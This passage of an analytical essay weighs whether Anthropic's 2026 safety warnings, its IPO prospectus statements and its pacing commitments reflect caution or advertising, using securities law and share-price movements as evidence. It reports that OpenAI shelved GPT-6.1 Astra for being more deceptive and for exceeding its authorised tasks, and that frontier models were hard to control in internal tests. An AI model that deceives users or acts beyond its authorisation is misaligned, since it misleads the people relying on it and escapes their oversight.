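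Anthropic understated its progress in August, two months after filing for the offering. This is good evidence against the advertising reading, because a company that wanted to excite investors would be unlikely to do that. It gives little support to the caution reading, because a company worried about the acceleration should have wanted the public to know how large it was. Anthropic may have misjudged the acceleration, or it may have played it down because the government had taken Anthropic's best model off the market in June and rivals could learn from the details. Anthropic later redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. The redaction would protect the public from a faster race, and it would also protect Anthropic's lead.

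The statement in the prospectus was also milder than METR's. METR had estimated a speed-up that had already happened, while Anthropic based its announcement on what it expected. If the company's main aim had been to impress investors, it could have cited an independent finding that its models were improving twice as fast. Anthropic made its announcement five days after METR published, so METR's assessment and legal advice probably influenced the timing more than the sales campaign did.

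### What securities law punishes

Under section 11 of the US Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue a company if the filing for its share offering, including the prospectus, contained a false statement of an important fact, or omitted one that the law required or that readers needed to avoid being misled. Investors do not have to prove that the company intended to deceive them, and the company is liable even if it took care. They can recover losses up to the offering price.

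If Anthropic had falsely written that its current models had already doubled the speed of its research, investors who lost money when progress disappointed them could have sued over the exaggeration. If it had said nothing, and the government had then restricted its models because they were improving too fast, investors could have sued over the omission and used METR's assessment to help show that the company knew.

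Forecasts carry legal risk too. In 1995 Congress gave companies some protection from lawsuits over forecasts, but excluded initial public offerings. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled that a sincere opinion is not false merely because it proves wrong, although it can mislead investors if the company omits important facts about its basis. A careful lawyer would therefore want Anthropic to say that it had based its judgement on expectations. The caveat is clearer than anything in Jan Leike's post about Opus 4 or Sam Altman's about GPT-5.3-Codex, and fear of lawsuits may be part of the reason.

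A prospectus must also contain a section on risk factors, where the company describes what could go wrong. Companies tend to make these sections long because a specific warning helps them defend themselves if the danger occurs. A warning there is therefore weak evidence of either caution or advertising. It can still mislead if the company presents something that has already happened as only a possibility.

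Anthropic's threshold statement is more believable than a launch post because the company could pay heavily under the law for getting it wrong. For the same reason, it is also weaker evidence of motive, since a company with no interest in safety might have written the same statement to protect itself in court.

### What Anthropic gave up in November

Eleven days after the shares began trading, Amodei (2026) announced several sacrifices in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. For its next model, Anthropic would delay pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. It would pause the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. It would also wait 14 days after training each model that advanced the frontier before using that model for research on making future models more capable.

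*Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (ABC News, 2026) reports that Anthropic moved pretraining from November to January and would delay it further if safety had not improved enough by then. Amodei called six weeks "substantial", because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He said no particular incident had prompted the decision. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) adds that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models.

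The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used a model to estimate how much time these measures would gain. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives the median estimates, which are very uncertain. The last row of the table covers Amodei's proposal for a law requiring every frontier company to wait 60 to 90 days.

| Measure | Estimated postponement |
|---|---|
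| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities: 2 to 3 days |
| 14-day wait, if Anthropic keeps it up | Full automation of AI research: about 2 weeks. Automation of nearly all white-collar work: about 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Full automation of AI research: about 2 months. Automation of nearly all white-collar work: about 3.5 to 5 months |

The six-week delay has so little effect because Anthropic's other research continues. If its staff discover a better training method in December, they can still use it in January. A 14-day wait would do more because it would apply to every new frontier model and delay each one's help in building the next. The training delay made the headlines, but Lifland considered it less important than the wait, even though he thought his model slightly underestimated the delay's effect.

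Others thought even the wait was trivial. The mathematician Olle Häggström had compared the AI race to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he wrote that Amodei was in effect proposing to slow down to 85 km/h.

These estimates measure how much the commitments help the public, not how much they cost Anthropic. A company could lose a great deal of money by delaying a model for six weeks, even if that delayed dangerous AI by only three days. If the new model would have raised Anthropic's sales by 20%, a six-week delay would cost about $1.1 billion at the annualised revenue of $47 billion that the company had reached in May. Sales in November were presumably higher, which would make the loss larger. The cost of the release pause depends on whether Anthropic had a stronger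 model that it could otherwise have sold. Raw Story's *Horror spreads as AI staffers secretly terrified* (2026), summarising an Axios investigation from six days before the essay, reports that Anthropic had stronger models but was struggling to make them safe enough to release.

The timing also makes it hard to see the commitments as a way to sell the offering, because Anthropic announced them after it had sold the shares. If it had expected the commitments to raise the price, it could have announced them during the roadshow. It may have feared that they would lower the price. That would fit less well with the view that Anthropic acted out of caution, since a company that puts caution first should be willing to disclose such commitments before investors pay. The shares still mattered to Anthropic after the sale because its staff and founders owned so many of them.

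Amodei is open about wanting a reputation for responsibility. He writes that when someone joins Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which then become much more interested in the practice. He thinks something similar sometimes happens with customers and the media. Anthropic therefore uses its safety measures to compete. Its stated aim is to make rivals copy them, but the reputation can also help it recruit and sell.

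By November, that reputation was in doubt. Nolan reports that several prominent safety researchers had broken with the company, and that a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. On the day of the stock market debut, more than 100 protesters gathered outside Anthropic's headquarters to call for a ban on AI that improves itself, and Coxon was among the speakers. The new commitments were partly a response to these critics, who already thought Anthropic's models were powerful and wanted proof that the company would restrain itself.

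### A model withheld for bad behaviour

OpenAI had also shelved a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in late September, for a less flattering reason. It had planned to release the model in October, but Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model does what people intend. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do.

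Mythos Preview could do something dangerous at its users' request, which customers may take as a sign of skill. GPT-6.1 Astra did things its users had not asked for, and a bank is unlikely to want an assistant that deceives it and exceeds its instructions.

The shelving is stronger evidence of caution than most designations. A sceptic could argue that it was still good advertising, since deception takes intelligence and OpenAI looked responsible for catching it. But announcing a dangerous skill and releasing the model with safeguards, as OpenAI had done with the original GPT-6 Astra, would have been a much better way to seem both powerful and responsible. OpenAI also had a reason to avoid bad news about its products, because it had filed confidentially for its own share offering in June. Still, it lost little by shelving the model. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* announced a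 later version in November, about a month after the date planned for the shelved model.

Anthropic's delay falls between the two kinds of warning. Amodei justified it by saying that security and alignment needed to improve, which implies that Anthropic's models are valuable enough to steal and do not yet behave well enough.

### Did the warnings raise Anthropic's value?

Anthropic's valuation rose sharply in the year before the offering, but so did its sales. According to Fortune (2026), the company was worth $183 billion in December 2025, about 20 times its annualised revenue of $9 billion at the end of that month. By June 2026 it was worth $965 billion, again about 20 times its annualised revenue, which had reached $47 billion in May. The $183 billion valuation came from a funding round some months before December, when revenue was smaller, so the multiple had probably fallen by June.

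Anthropic announced Mythos Preview between those two dates. If the warning had convinced investors that the company was much stronger than its sales suggested, they should have been willing to pay more for each dollar of revenue, and there is no sign that they were. This test is rough because valuations usually fall relative to revenue as companies grow, so a steady ratio could hide some benefit from the publicity.

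Anthropic's warning that its next model was too dangerous to sell might also have increased revenue, by impressing customers who then bought other Claude models, but revenue grew at a similar rate before and after the announcement. Annualised revenue more than tripled in the three months before it, growing by almost half each month, and rose from $30 billion to $47 billion in the month or so afterwards.

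Analysts and investors mostly discussed Anthropic's business. In June, PitchBook (2026), a financial data firm, pointed to the company's revenue, 80% of which came from businesses, and to its more than 1,000 customers spending over $1 million a year, but wanted to know more about profit margins before accepting the $965 billion valuation. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, a compilation of public reporting, gives first-quarter revenue of $4.8 billion and projected second-quarter revenue of $10.9 billion, which would bring the first operating profit. Investors were evidently still concerned with finances in November, after two months of warnings from Coxon and Amodei. Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026) reported that month that they were challenging a valuation of $1.5 trillion because growth had slowed and the company had committed $895.4 billion to infrastructure, about 19 years of revenue at May's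 rate.

The offering then went better than market conditions suggested it would. Barmann (2026), in *Anthropic Is Pressing on With Thursday IPO, Despite a Spooked Market*, wrote that OpenAI's decision to delay its own offering, probably until 2027, was looking wiser by the day. Yet Anthropic priced its shares at $83, above the range it had announced nine days earlier. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*, reported that they opened at $111.50, which briefly made the company worth more than $2 trillion. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, reported that they closed their first day at just over $97, on a day when US share indexes reached seven-month lows. Investors knew about the threshold statement by then, but they also knew about the revenue, and shares in popular companies often rise on their first day, so the price doesn't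 show how much any of these contributed.

The following two weeks are more useful because several different kinds of news arrived within days of each other. On 24 November Axios, citing more than two dozen sources, reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their most powerful models could be released safely. Sources said the models were hard or even impossible to control in internal tests. Anthropic's shares fell into the $70s that week, below the offer price, though the report should have raised them if investors simply rewarded frightening claims about unreleased models. Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Stock Spiking as Rumors Fly That It's Discovered Something Earth-Shaking*, blames a scandal at the chip company Nvidia that had set off a sell-off across the industry. The Axios report may have helped or hurt the price a little, but it plainly did not prevent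 the fall.

The shares recovered when investors heard rumours that Anthropic had found a way to defeat widely used encryption. They rose about 11% on Friday 27 November and 15.9% on Monday 30 November, when they closed at $106.45. Amodei published his essay on the Monday, and a headline on Nolan's article connected the rise to the essay ("its shares jump on the news"). But nearly two-fifths of the two-day rise came on the Friday, before the essay. The whole market was also rising, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (2026) reports that the Nasdaq gained 1.45% on the Monday. Reuters reported the same day that Anthropic was planning an announcement about encryption, which Tangermann considered the largest factor.

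Nolan reports that Anthropic's shares were up roughly 7% when the market opened after the essay. If the essay caused all of that rise beyond the market's 1.45% gain for the day, which is a very generous assumption, it would have added around $90 billion to the company's value. This estimate uses a count of about 18 billion shares, judging by Anthropic's value on the first morning. The gain would far exceed any sales the company could plausibly have lost from a six-week delay. The true effect was probably much smaller, and nobody at Anthropic could have counted on it beforehand. Still, investors clearly did not punish the company for slowing down, so a training delay is a less costly signal than it first appears.

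The encryption rumour is the best evidence from 2026 that talk of a dangerous ability can raise a company's value. Breaking encryption would be among the most harmful things an AI could do, and investors apparently responded to the rumour by buying. Anthropic had not confirmed the rumour, so it was not a designation, and some experts thought it overblown. The rumour suggested a specific technical achievement, unlike the Axios report, which described models that their makers could not control.

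On 3 December, US agencies said that recent advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat" to the cryptography in use. Anthropic's shares reached a record of $123.18 during the day, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (2026). If investors had been buying the shares because of the danger, the agencies' reassurance should have lowered the price. More likely, they valued the AI's ability to make discoveries in cryptography, whether or not anyone's messages were at risk.
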